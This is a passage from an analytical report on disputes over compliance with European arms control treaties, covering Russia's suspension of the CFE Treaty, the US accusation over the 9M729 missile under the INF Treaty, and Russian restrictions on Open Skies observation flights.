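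The American forces in Bulgaria and Romania were to be rotating units of a brigade based in Germany. Russia expected 5,000 troops in each country. The United States replied in a legal analysis that the treaty allowed members of one group to station forces in countries of the other if the host agreed and the group ceilings were not exceeded. The four states that had not adjusted their territorial ceilings had already cut their forces well below those ceilings and promised to make the change when the adapted treaty came into force. Lachowski notes that at the end of 2007 Russia quietly dropped its demand for this change.

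Whether the treaty's real flaws were material depends on what Russia needed from it. In January 2007 Russia declared 23,266 weapons against an allowance of 28,216, leaving nearly a fifth of its quota unused. The Russian analyst Alexander Khramchikhin pointed this out in a Moscow military newspaper that August. He added that NATO and the United States had been reducing their forces in Europe, that the states outside the treaty were no reason to abandon it, and that NATO could build a superiority of ten to fifteen times over Russia without the treaty, compared with two or three times under it. By this reasoning, the treaty protected Russia more than it constrained it, even though it did not cover the Baltic states.

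The flank limits did constrain Russia, but they are missing from the list of six circumstances. Russia's June timetable would have abolished them, and the Foreign Ministry's July statement described them as an obstacle to fighting terrorism. In December, abolishing them for Russian territory was one of the five conditions for Russia's return to the treaty. Boese reports that Russia wanted to keep the flank limits on other states, including Norway, Turkey and Georgia. The adapted treaty kept a modified version of the limits on Russia, so ratifying it, as Russia demanded, would not have satisfied Russia. Rydmark doubts that dropping the flank rules would have been enough either, because by then Russia had too little to gain from the treaty.

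Missile defence probably affected the timing of the suspension more than its substance. American and British newspapers treated the suspension as a reply to the interceptors, a reading Putin had encouraged in April. But Russia was denouncing a "legal black hole" in the Baltic states as early as 2004, and it asked the other parties to apply the adapted treaty provisionally in 2006, before the dispute over interceptors came to a head. Lachowski regards the missile plan as extraneous to the treaty and says that the difference in 2007 was Russia's stronger economy, approaching elections and reduced patience. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, thought Moscow was mixing the treaty with missile defence, American bases and the status of Kosovo in the hope of winning a trade on at least one of them.

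Russia's complaint about the treaty's coverage was mostly sincere and partly true, but it was incomplete. Russia also wanted more freedom to deploy forces on its own southern border than any repair of the treaty's membership or groups would have given it. Outsiders could work this out from Russia's public demands, but not from the official list alone.

### What NATO offered

At the June conference, NATO members proposed replacing the Russian troops in Moldova with international peacekeepers and creating a voluntary fund to help destroy or remove the ammunition there. Germany offered to lead a fact-finding mission to Gudauta, a Georgian base that Russia claimed it had left, though Georgia insisted it had not. According to Arms Control Today's *Conventional Arms Treaty Dispute Persists*, the Russian delegation dismissed the proposals as nothing new and demanded that NATO members begin ratifying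 without conditions.

Over the summer the United States worked out a larger offer, which the alliance adopted as its "parallel actions package". NATO countries would begin ratifying the adapted treaty while Russia resumed its withdrawals, and would try to finish once Russia had left Georgia and Moldova or reached a settlement acceptable to them. Once the treaty was in force, the Baltic states and Slovenia would join and accept limits, NATO members would consider lowering their ceilings "where possible", and the alliance would listen to Russia's case on the flanks.

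This would have closed the gap in coverage, since the Baltic states could not join the original treaty. It also dropped NATO's earlier demand that Russia move first. But Russia would have had to leave Moldova's breakaway region of Trans-Dniester before it got most of what it wanted, and it would have got only a discussion of the flank limits. Moscow made its withdrawal from Trans-Dniester conditional on a political settlement there, but Lachowski argues that Russia itself prevented one by supporting the separatist authorities. Russia did better in Georgia, where it handed over its base at Akhalkalaki in June 2007 and the one at Batumi in November, a month before the suspension took effect.

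NATO might have tested whether Russia's objections were sincere by ratifying the adapted treaty first. If the treaty had come into force and Russia had still refused inspections over the flanks, its reasons would have been much plainer. In the Arms Control Association's *CFE Treaty Regime Remains Vital to Europe, Russia, and the United States* (2007), Daryl Kimball, the association's head, urged the allies to start ratification and reduce their unused allowances, and urged Russia to withdraw its remaining troops. Among the allies, Germany and France favoured concessions, while others held firmly to the link with Georgia and Moldova. In August 2008 Russia and Georgia went to war, Russia recognised Georgia's two breakaway regions as independent states, and talks on bringing the adapted treaty into force broke off.

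### Consequences

Azerbaijan was the quickest to use the crisis. In 2006 it had notified the other parties that it held more tanks and heavy artillery than the treaty allowed. By 2007 it had 99 tanks above its limit of 220 and 71 artillery pieces above its limit of 285. At first it blamed delays in disposing of old equipment while it modernised. It also accused Armenia of hiding up to 316 tanks in Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory over which the two countries had fought. At the Vienna conference, it cited Russia's threatened suspension to declare that it too faced force majeure, and hinted that it would raise its quotas. Lachowski calls this a pretext, and the timing supports his view, because Azerbaijan had exceeded its limits before Russia made its threat. Armenia warned of a domino effect.

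The larger parties responded slowly. On 11 December 2007 Britain reserved the right to treat a suspension as a material breach, and on 17 December the United States objected that Russia's obligations remained in force. In July 2008 Russia formally replied that its right to withdraw included a right to suspend. NATO states went on sending Russia their data, while Russia supplied only summary totals. After another round of talks failed, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands announced on 22 November 2011 that they would stop giving Russia data and notifications and stop accepting its inspectors. They kept to the treaty's numerical limits and continued to carry it out with all the other parties.

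Russia kept attending the Joint Consultative Group until March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea. That month, *CFE Is Dead, Military Deterrence Is Back* (2015), a commentary in The Moscow Times, argued that the suspension had allowed Russia to deploy troops to Crimea and the Ukrainian border. This is hard to test, and the treaty would not have physically stopped a government determined to invade. Russia had been well below its overall limits in 2007, so its main gain was probably that it could concentrate forces in the south without reporting them or letting anyone count them.

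Russia gave formal notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023. The notice repeated two complaints from 2007, about NATO's enlargement and the unratified adaptation of the treaty, and added a complaint about transfers of conventional arms, which Graef, in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, presumes were to Ukraine. According to the notice, the "last straw" was that Finland had joined NATO while remaining outside the treaty. Russia had made the same complaint about the Baltic states, with which it shares a shorter border, but Finland applied to join NATO only after Russia invaded Ukraine. At the conference that followed, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the other parties that Russia would not change its decision. OSW, a Polish research institute, judged that the withdrawal had no practical military significance after sixteen years of suspension.

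Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary. In most of their notes to the Dutch government, they gave the same ground, a fundamental change of circumstances, which the law of treaties recognises as a reason to suspend. They cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its departure from the treaty, both of which were evident without inspections. Several governments said they were suspending rather than withdrawing so that they could resume the treaty later. Germany waited 150 days before its suspension took effect, as Russia had in 2007. By the end of 2023, 19 of the 29 remaining parties had notified a suspension. Kazakhstan, one of the few states that had ratified the adapted treaty, followed in December 2025.

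## The claim of a hidden violation that inspections could not settle: the INF Treaty

Anyone could check most of Russia's complaints about the CFE Treaty, because the treaty's membership and declared weapons totals were public. But the American complaint about the INF Treaty rested on missile tests that only intelligence agencies had watched. The United States accused Russia of secretly building a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the two sides no longer had the right to inspect each other's sites.

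### How the treaty measured range

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Each sent inspectors to the other's declared missile sites and kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's assembly plants. The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped in 2001, several years before the disputed Russian tests began.

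Inspectors would have struggled with this dispute anyway, because they could have recorded a cruise missile's length and markings without learning whether its range broke the treaty. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc, so the treaty took its longest test flight as its range. A cruise missile can turn in flight, so the treaty counted the greatest distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. A single flight is unlikely to reveal that distance, according to the Congressional Research Service, and analysts also need estimates of the missile's fuel and weight.

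The treaty also banned missiles and launchers by type. If one missile of a type had a banned range, every missile of that type was illegal, and so was every launcher of a type that had fired one. Russia's standard short-range missile system, the Iskander, was legal, but if Russia had tested the new missile from an Iskander launcher, it would have had to destroy all such launchers, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Saving the INF Treaty* (2018).

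### Two sets of flights

The treaty allowed each side to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from the ground, provided that it used a fixed launcher at a test site. The launcher had to be used only for tests and be distinguishable from launchers for ground-based missiles. Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, told reporters in November 2018 that Russia had exploited this rule. According to his statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia first flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometres, then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres.

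Either set of flights could have been lawful on its own. The long flights were lawful if Russia meant the missile for ships or aircraft, and the short flights from a mobile launcher were lawful if the missile could fly no farther than 500 kilometres. But if Russia used the same missile in both, the mobile launches showed that it was meant for use on land, and the long flights showed that it could fly farther than 500 kilometres.

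The accusation therefore depended on the claim that it was the same missile, and Washington never published its evidence for that. Coats acknowledged that the 9M729 closely resembled other cruise missiles its manufacturer, Novator, was then developing. He thought Russia had counted on its legal missiles, tested at the same site, to hide the illegal one. The resemblance could also have led American analysts to make an honest mistake and attribute a naval missile's long flight to the 9M729.

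Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official under President Obama, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile. It first thought the missile might be for ships or aircraft, and learned only later in the tests that it was ground-launched. This would explain why the administration waited until late 2011 to tell Congress, until May 2013 to raise the matter with Russia and until July 2014 to make it public. Some members of Congress suspected a political reason, and two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate was debating in 2010.

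Russia began deploying the missile in December 2016, according to press reports that a senior American general confirmed the following March. The Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits* cites a Wall Street Journal report that by the end of January 2019 American intelligence agencies counted four battalions with just under 100 missiles, including spares.

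### What Russia said

Russia first said it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. The State Department replied in its 2017 compliance report that it had given Moscow more than enough information to identify the missile, including the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that built the system and the coordinates of the tests. That November, Washington published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not fly to a range the treaty banned.

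A year later, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, repeated the figure at the display near Moscow in January 2019, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Presses Claim In Cold War Missile-Pact Dispute*. The 9M729 was 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728, an older and legal missile of the same family. Russian officers said that the extra length held a heavier warhead and a new guidance system, and that the missile had slightly less range than its predecessor. This was physically plausible, since a heavier missile with the same fuel flies less far. But the audience saw a launcher, a closed container and a diagram, and could not measure the fuel tank. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United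 States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, find it unclear whether the container or the launcher held a 9M729.

Matveyevsky also said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, evidently not counting intercontinental missiles, had flown less than the treaty's limit. This contradicted Coats, who had described flights of well over 500 kilometres in those years. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, argued on the day of the display that Washington should say exactly which Russian statement was false. Either Matveyevsky was wrong about the distances, or the long flights had taken place elsewhere. Podvig thought the second explanation unlikely because the coordinates on the Russian slides were probably the ones the Americans had supplied. He also noticed that Matveyevsky's table left out naval missiles, so it was unclear whether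 the denial covered them.

The denial also fits poorly with what Russia reportedly argued a year earlier. According to the Carnegie Endowment, at a December 2017 meeting American officials gave the date and place of a disputed launch, and the Russians answered that the tests were legal under the rule for fixed launchers. Russia needed that rule only if the missile had flown more than 500 kilometres. The Carnegie account may be inexact, and Russia may have meant that the tests would have been legal even if the missile had flown that far. Still, Coats said that Russia had refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher flights, which mattered most.

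Washington did not adopt Podvig's suggestion in the form he proposed. In July 2019 the State Department dismissed the display as "completely controlled" by Russia and repeated that the 9M729 had flown to banned ranges. That statement contradicted the general but included no date or distance that outsiders could compare with his table.

### Evidence that only governments could see

Washington had some reason to withhold details, because a full account of a test can reveal which satellite, radar or intercepted signal recorded it, and Russia could then have hidden its next tests better. Coats said that Russia kept asking for information to learn how the Americans had detected the violation. A wrongly accused government would have asked for the same information, so the requests were not evidence of guilt or innocence.

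Outside experts spent more than three years guessing which missile the United States meant. Some suspected the R-500, a cruise missile for the Iskander, while others suspected the RS-26, a ballistic missile, or a naval missile fired from the wrong kind of launcher. The Carnegie Endowment accused the United States of inconsistency because it seemed to move from the R-500 to the naval Kalibr and then to the 9M729. But the Congressional Research Service records that Obama administration officials had ruled out the R-500, and it attributes most of the speculation to people outside government. If so, the government's account changed less than its critics thought, and secrecy made it look inconsistent.

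Outsiders could also consider where Russia tested the missile, which according to press reports was Kapustin Yar, in the west of the country. *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, observed that Russia needs landing areas in Kazakhstan to test anything but short-range missiles from that site, and that nobody had published information on such a flight by the 9M729. This check works well for a ballistic missile but less well for a cruise missile, which can fly loops over its own test range, because the treaty measured range along the path flown.

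America's allies had better access to the evidence but were slow to commit themselves. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December the alliance's foreign ministers said they had concluded that Russia was in violation. They may have seen better evidence in the meantime, and they may also have wanted to support Trump, who had announced on 20 October that the United States would leave the treaty. Coats did not publicly explain the two sets of flights until 30 November, almost six weeks after the decision that the explanation was supposed to justify.

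### Three accusations against the United States

Russia answered with three accusations of its own, and it pressed them harder after Washington went public in 2014. The first was about the target missiles that the United States fired to test its missile defence interceptors. Some used engines from retired Minuteman II long-range missiles, and one, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia argued that these targets had the same characteristics as banned missiles. The United States replied that the treaty banned missiles tested or deployed to deliver weapons, that the targets had never carried warheads, and that the treaty expressly allowed the use of older booster stages for research. The American answer seems sufficient under the treaty's wording.

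Russia's second accusation, about armed drones, had some basis in the treaty's text. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and banned ground-launched ones that delivered weapons over the prohibited distances. Some American drones took off from the ground, flew that far and dropped bombs. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 2014 that the treaty did not restrict "two-way, reusable" aircraft. It is sensible to distinguish these from missiles, which do not return, but the treaty's definition did not do so. The negotiators of 1987 probably never considered armed drones. The Carnegie Endowment proposed that the two governments write a separate definition for them, which would have been a reasonable way to settle the point.

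The third accusation was the most serious. Since May 2016 the United States had operated a missile defence site in Romania that used the Mk-41, a vertical launcher designed for warships, to launch its interceptors. On ships, the Mk-41 also fires the Tomahawk, a cruise missile whose range would have made it illegal on land under the treaty. Russia said that the Romanian launchers could also fire Tomahawks and therefore violated the treaty.

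The treaty's definitions of ground launchers and ground-launched missiles were circular. A ground launcher was illegal if it was meant for ground-launched cruise missiles of banned range, and a missile counted as ground-launched if it flew from a ground launcher. The Americans pointed out that nobody had tested the Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land. They added that the version in Romania shared some structural parts with the naval one but lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch an offensive missile.

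The first of these replies was probably enough in law. The second concerned equipment inside a building that Russia had no right to inspect. Earlier treaties had required "functionally related observable differences" in such cases, meaning visible features that make a system unable to do the banned job. The INF Treaty did not require them for launchers of this kind, and the Congressional Research Service thought the United States might do well to reassure Russia further, though it was not obliged to. Russia thus had much the same difficulty with the Mk-41 as the United States had with the 9M729, since neither could judge from the outside what the other's equipment could do.

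On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher, which was lawful by then. The test confirmed part of the Russian complaint by showing that a Mk-41 with the right equipment could fire a cruise missile from land. It did not show that the launchers in Romania had that equipment, so it neither proved a violation nor refuted the American account of the site. The United States almost certainly began preparing the test before the treaty ended, but it had announced research on missiles of this class in December 2017, and the treaty allowed research that stopped short of flight tests.

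The US Army later adopted the Typhon, a ground launcher that uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that the army took it to the Philippines in 2024.

### The commission and the offer of a display

The Special Verification Commission, the treaty's standing body, had not met since 2000. The United States called a meeting for November 2016, more than two years after its public accusation. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also sent delegates because they had inherited the treaty from the Soviet Union. The State Department said that the delegates had discussed compliance but did not disclose what any of them said. At the end of a second meeting, in December 2017, the delegations jointly affirmed that the treaty was important. Less than a week later, the United States imposed sanctions on two Russian companies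 involved in the missile.

These two meetings were part of a longer effort. The United States raised the violation in more than 30 bilateral meetings over six years, including six between technical experts, according to State Department figures repeated by Voice of America. The number of meetings is evidence against the idea that Washington made the accusation simply to get out of the treaty. However, the commission did not meet in 2019, when the treaty was ending.

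Several proposals from outside government might have produced evidence about the missile's range. SIPRI suggested a one-time exchange in which Americans would visit the missile units at Kapustin Yar and Elanskiy, a base in central Russia, and Russians would visit the missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. The Carnegie Endowment suggested a standing group of technical experts and an American visit to the test range. The Congressional Research Service noted that, in the commission, the United States could have listed the suspicious tests and Russia could have supplied its own flight data for both sides to examine. Exchanging flight data would have addressed the disputed range most directly, but Russia would have had to admit that the flights took place.

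For a long time Russia would not even show the 9M729 missile. In December 2018 Ryabkov said that the treaty did not require a display and that one would set an undesirable precedent while the Americans were trying to learn about Russian missile development, according to Sputnik (2018), a Russian state news agency. On 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats in Geneva offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range if the United States demonstrated that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles.

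The United States refused. Its negotiator, Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson, said that seeing a missile "does not confirm the distance that missile can travel" (The Washington Times, 2019, citing the Guardian), and accused Moscow of refusing a proper inspection. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov complained that Washington had turned down an inspection. Both could truthfully say this because they disagreed about whether a display counted as an inspection. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, whose government wanted to save the treaty, also thought that looking at one missile would not be enough. The refusal is weak evidence about whether Washington wanted to stay in the treaty, since the offer would not have settled the missile's range. But refusing also meant that the United States did not have to show Russia the launchers in Romania.

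The United States had also narrowed Russia's options for complying. Reuters' *Russia Must Scrap or Alter Missiles to Comply With INF Treaty* (2018) reported that in early December Thompson offered Russia a choice of getting rid of the missile, getting rid of the launcher or verifiably changing the system so that it could not exceed the limit. By the January talks, the United States would accept only the verified destruction of all the missiles, launchers and supporting equipment. The treaty's rule about types supports the harsher demand, because shortening the range of some missiles would not have made a banned type legal. But that demand also meant that Russia could comply only by accepting the accusation. If the accusation had been mistaken, Russia would have had to scrap about 100 legal missiles to disprove it.

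### Whether the missile mattered

The United States detected the 9M729 without any inspections. It knew of the tests in 2008 and suspected a violation by 2011, five years before Russia deployed the missile. That met the standard Paul Nitze gave the Senate in 1988, which was that monitoring should give some sign of cheating before a militarily meaningful deployment. The United States complained that Russia had violated the treaty and that no inspection on offer could prove otherwise, but it never claimed that its monitoring had failed.

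It is harder to say how much the violation mattered. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, wrote before his confirmation in 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". SIPRI agreed, arguing that Russia could already hit any part of Europe with missiles launched from ships, aircraft or silos. A hundred cruise missiles were also few compared with the 1,846 missiles Moscow had given up.

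The counterargument is that truck-mounted missiles are cheap, easy to hide and hard to destroy. Coats said that they would let Russia threaten European bases without using up its naval or strategic missiles. General Paul Selva, the vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed that Russia had deployed the 9M729 to threaten NATO. Even if the missile's military value was modest, it violated the treaty's main provision. Mattis himself thought that letting the violation stand could undermine every other arms control agreement, and by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable".

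### The other reason, China

When Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he cited both Russia's violation and the fact that China, which had never been a party, was building up the same kind of missile. Most of China's missile inventory was in the banned range. Beijing had no interest in joining the treaty, which the Arms Control Association estimated would have required it to destroy 95 per cent of its ballistic missiles.

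Scrapping every 9M729 would not have removed China's missiles, so an administration that left mainly because of China would have left even if Russia had complied. Some evidence suggests that this was the case. Less than a year before Trump announced the withdrawal, the administration had reaffirmed the treaty, and a senior diplomat had called it "a pillar of international security and stability". The accusation against Russia hardly changed in the meantime. Russia got 60 days to comply only after Trump's announcement, and only because the European allies asked for them, according to Topychkanov and Davis. When the White House (2019) announced the formal steps in February, it welcomed the end of a disadvantage for the American military.

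The evidence against pretext is that the administration kept the treaty for its first 21 months while it tried talks, sanctions and the commission. It also said until the end that Russia could save the treaty by destroying the missile. That offer carried little risk if Washington was sure that Russia would refuse, but a president determined to leave over China did not need to make it. Members of the administration probably also differed among themselves. The Pentagon and Congress both wanted missiles of the banned class, partly to put pressure on Russia, and Congress had voted in 2017 for a programme to develop one.

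Russia called the accusation a pretext, but it had its own reasons to dislike the treaty. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. In 2013 Putin described the Soviet decision to give up such missiles as "questionable at best". Russia could have withdrawn on six months' notice, citing China much as Trump later did. Coats believed that it stayed in so that it could build its missiles while the United States remained bound. If so, Russia avoided having to withdraw and justify its decision publicly, and left the United States to bear the political consequences of ending the treaty.

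### Debris in Ukraine

For six years after the treaty ended, the public evidence about the missile's range did not change. In October 2025, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia was firing 9M729s at his country. A second Ukrainian official said Russia had launched the missile 23 times since 21 August and twice in 2022, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). A military source said that one missile, fired on 5 October, had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. It hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv in western Ukraine, and two fragments carried the marking 9M729.

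Lapaiivka is over 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so a missile with a range of 480 kilometres could not have reached it from Russia. This argument assumes that Russia fired from its own soil and that the fragments came from that strike, but it does not rely on the Ukrainian figure for the launch point. *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* (Balmforth, 2026) added photographs of debris from four regions of western Ukraine. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, said that they appeared to show the 9M729, and analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. The Ukrainian prosecutor's office confirmed the distance of more than 1,200 kilometres in writing. In May the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) treated Russia's use of the missile as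 confirmed, and later that month UNN's *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile* reported further marked debris in the grounds of a school.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has good reason to embarrass Russia, but the specialists who examined the images had no such motive. Independent estimates of the range are also far above the Russian figure. The lowest in The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025) is 1,700 kilometres. A flight in 2025 cannot show directly how far the missile flew in tests before 2015, and Russia could in principle have given it a bigger fuel tank after the treaty ended. The simpler explanation is that the Americans were right and that the general at the display was wrong about the range.

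Russia had announced on 4 August 2025, less than three weeks before the series of strikes began, that it would no longer observe its 2019 moratorium, under which it had promised not to deploy missiles of the banned class in any region until the United States did. NATO dismissed the promise because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin offered to let inspectors confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the American launchers in Romania and Poland. The United States said in the winter of 2021–2022 that it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but it left the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine.

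When Russia ended the moratorium, it cited American deployments of ground-launched missiles, including the Typhon in the Philippines and Australia. Those deployments were real, and the Typhon was the kind of weapon Russia had warned could come from the Mk-41. But the moratorium had never removed the 9M729s Russia already had. Podvig saw the timing of the strikes as a sign that Russia had taken the moratorium seriously. If the Ukrainian count is right, the two launches in 2022 make that less certain, though firing a missile in a war is different from stationing it permanently in a region.

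William Alberque, an American who had worked on arms control at NATO, wrote after the first reports from Ukraine that experts who had doubted the accusation should apologise. He said that Trump may have handled the matter undiplomatically, but that "this was a bipartisan decision". The finding of a violation was bipartisan, since the Obama administration made it in 2014 and the Trump administration repeated it, but the withdrawal was more contested. In January 2019 Democratic senators introduced a bill to withhold money for new missiles of the banned class. Obama's officials had the same evidence of a violation and kept the United States in the treaty, but by October 2018 Russia had deployed the missile, and the United States had a president who also wanted to counter China.

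## The claim that monitoring flights were obstructed and misused: Open Skies

The INF dispute was about a missile, but the Open Skies Treaty limited no weapons, so when the United States left it in 2020 the dispute was about the monitoring itself. Washington accused Russia of obstructing observation flights it had agreed to accept, and of using its own flights over the United States to pick targets. America's allies largely accepted that Russia had obstructed flights. The evidence for the targeting accusation remains secret.

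### How an observation flight worked

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Moscow refused, and President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. Under the treaty that followed, each party had to accept up to a set number of flights each year and could make no more than that number itself. This quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for countries such as Germany and Britain, and two for Portugal. According to *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (Richter 2020), no party could use more than half of its quota over one country, so the United States and Russia could each fly over the other at most 21 times a year.

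Under the official text of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), the observing state gave at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrived but did not disclose the route until the team had landed. The host then had four hours to accept the flight plan or propose changes, and the two sides had eight hours to agree. The flight could begin 24 hours after the team submitted its plan and had to end within 96 hours of the team's arrival. The host therefore had about a day after learning the route to hide anything along it.

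The flight plan could cover any point on the host's territory. At least two monitors from the host country and an interpreter flew on the aircraft. To prevent photography on the way in, the camera windows had covers that the crew could not open from inside, and the host's inspectors checked them. The cameras' ground resolution could be no better than 30 centimetres, so objects closer together than that would merge in the picture. Richter notes that this is enough to tell a battle tank from other armoured vehicles, and that the best commercial satellites can match it.

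Any party could request copies of the pictures from any flight. Because both sides had taken part in collecting them, neither could easily call them fakes, which made them more useful in a public dispute than satellite images from one government. Aircraft could also fly below clouds and change route more easily than a satellite. By 2020 the parties had made more than 1,500 flights, including about 200 American flights over Russia and Belarus and about 70 Russian flights over the United States.

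### The limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a heavily armed Russian region of about 15,000 square kilometres on the Baltic coast, between Poland and Lithuania. Observers who took off from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow, could fly up to 5,500 kilometres and divide that distance as they liked. In April 2014 a Polish team flew about 1,500 of those kilometres over Kaliningrad. The flight lasted several hours, and the authorities had to close the local airspace to other aircraft. Russia then limited flights over the region to 500 kilometres.

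Poland had kept to the treaty, which gave observation flights priority over regular air traffic and set no separate distance limit for Kaliningrad. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a question-and-answer document published after the American announcement, that such flights were costly and that Russia had tried in vain to agree on some restraint. These were reasonable grounds to ask the other parties to change the rules, but Russia changed them without their agreement.

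Russia based its legal defence on an annex that allows a separate flight-distance limit for detached territory. Graef explains that the annex applies only if the territory is more than 600 kilometres from the mainland, or lies beyond 35 per cent of the maximum flight distance from an Open Skies airfield. Kaliningrad meets neither condition. Russia could properly have set a limit for flights that began at Kaliningrad's airfield, which it opened to observers in 2014, but it applied the limit to flights from Kubinka as well. The treaty's consultative commission had also decided in 2004 that parties must not shorten the distances allowed from existing airfields. Russia answered that the maximum flight distance from Kubinka was still 5,500 kilometres.

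Russia's Foreign Ministry also claimed an American precedent for its limit, since flights from the airfield in Alaska had a limit too. But that limit of 3,000 kilometres, unlike Russia's, was in the text of the treaty, which every party had accepted on joining.

The practical loss was small. Russia calculated that a single 500-kilometre flight could photograph between 77 and 98 per cent of Kaliningrad, depending on the camera, but only 2.7 per cent of Alaska. The comparison mostly reflects Alaska's size. The Kaliningrad figure matters more, and Graef allows that it may be true, though he points out that good coverage gives no legal right to a limit. By the same arithmetic, a 1,500-kilometre flight could have covered the region between two and three times over, so the limit mainly denied observers a second look at the same sites. A second look has some value against mobile missiles, which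 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said worried him. But Russia still learned the route only about a day ahead, so it could not count on any particular base escaping the cameras.

The United States had already retaliated in 2017 by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii, the home of its Pacific Fleet, to 900 kilometres and withdrawing overnight stops for Russian crews at two air bases. Russia responded by reducing the number of airfields that American flights could use from January 2018 (The Moscow Times, 2017). The Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the treaty allowed distance limits only for flights from designated Open Skies airfields, and that the Hawaiian airfield was a refuelling stop. It also argued that a correctly calculated limit would have been at least 1,160 kilometres. Washington regarded its restrictions as lawful countermeasures to a Russian violation. Richter argues that the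 situation had not worsened since then, so the dispute over Kaliningrad cannot explain why the United States left in 2020.

### The strip along the Georgian border

The treaty barred observers from flying within ten kilometres of the border with a state that was not a party. Russia had treated Georgia's breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states since the 2008 war. Neither had joined the treaty, so in 2010 Russia began to keep observers at least ten kilometres from its borders with them. Almost every other party regarded the two regions as part of Georgia, which had joined, so in their view the rule did not apply.

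Russia's reading follows if the two regions are states. The other parties could not accept that they were without giving up their position on Georgia's borders, and Russia could not easily drop the claim without undermining its own position. The consultative commission had no way to settle this question. Pompeo also objected that Russia had designated an airfield in Crimea, which it had annexed from Ukraine in 2014, as a refuelling stop for observers. Russia replied that if it had not offered access to Crimea, Washington would have accused it of hiding military bases there.

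Observers lost very little coverage. The strip amounted to 0.02 per cent of Russian territory, according to the Foreign Ministry, and Graef notes that American panoramic cameras could photograph ground more than ten kilometres away when flown high enough in good weather.

In 2012 Georgia stopped accepting Russian flights, a larger restriction than the one it was protesting. Russia complained, with some justification, that Washington showed no concern. In October 2017 Russia requested a flight over Georgia for 2018, and Georgia refused to approve that year's programme as a whole. Because the commission worked by consensus, no regular flights took place anywhere in 2018.

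Russia made two concessions to restart the flights. In the spring of 2018 it lifted its ban on flights over the strip, on condition that Georgia admit Russian flights, and that autumn it did not ask for a flight over Georgia. Georgia kept its ban, and in April 2019 Russia refused to let a Swedish, German and American team fly over the strip. Richter suggested a compromise in which a Western state would take Russian guests on one of its own flights over Georgia, and everyone would declare that this had no bearing on the status of the two regions. Neither government would have had to give up much, but nobody had much interest in the idea. Richter thought Washington did not want a solution and Moscow showed little initiative.

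### The flight over the Tsentr exercise

In September 2019 an American and Canadian team planned a flight in two parts over central Siberia, where Russia was holding a large military exercise called Tsentr. Russia approved the plan without changes, but on 20 September its air traffic controllers forbade the second part, which would have crossed the exercise area.

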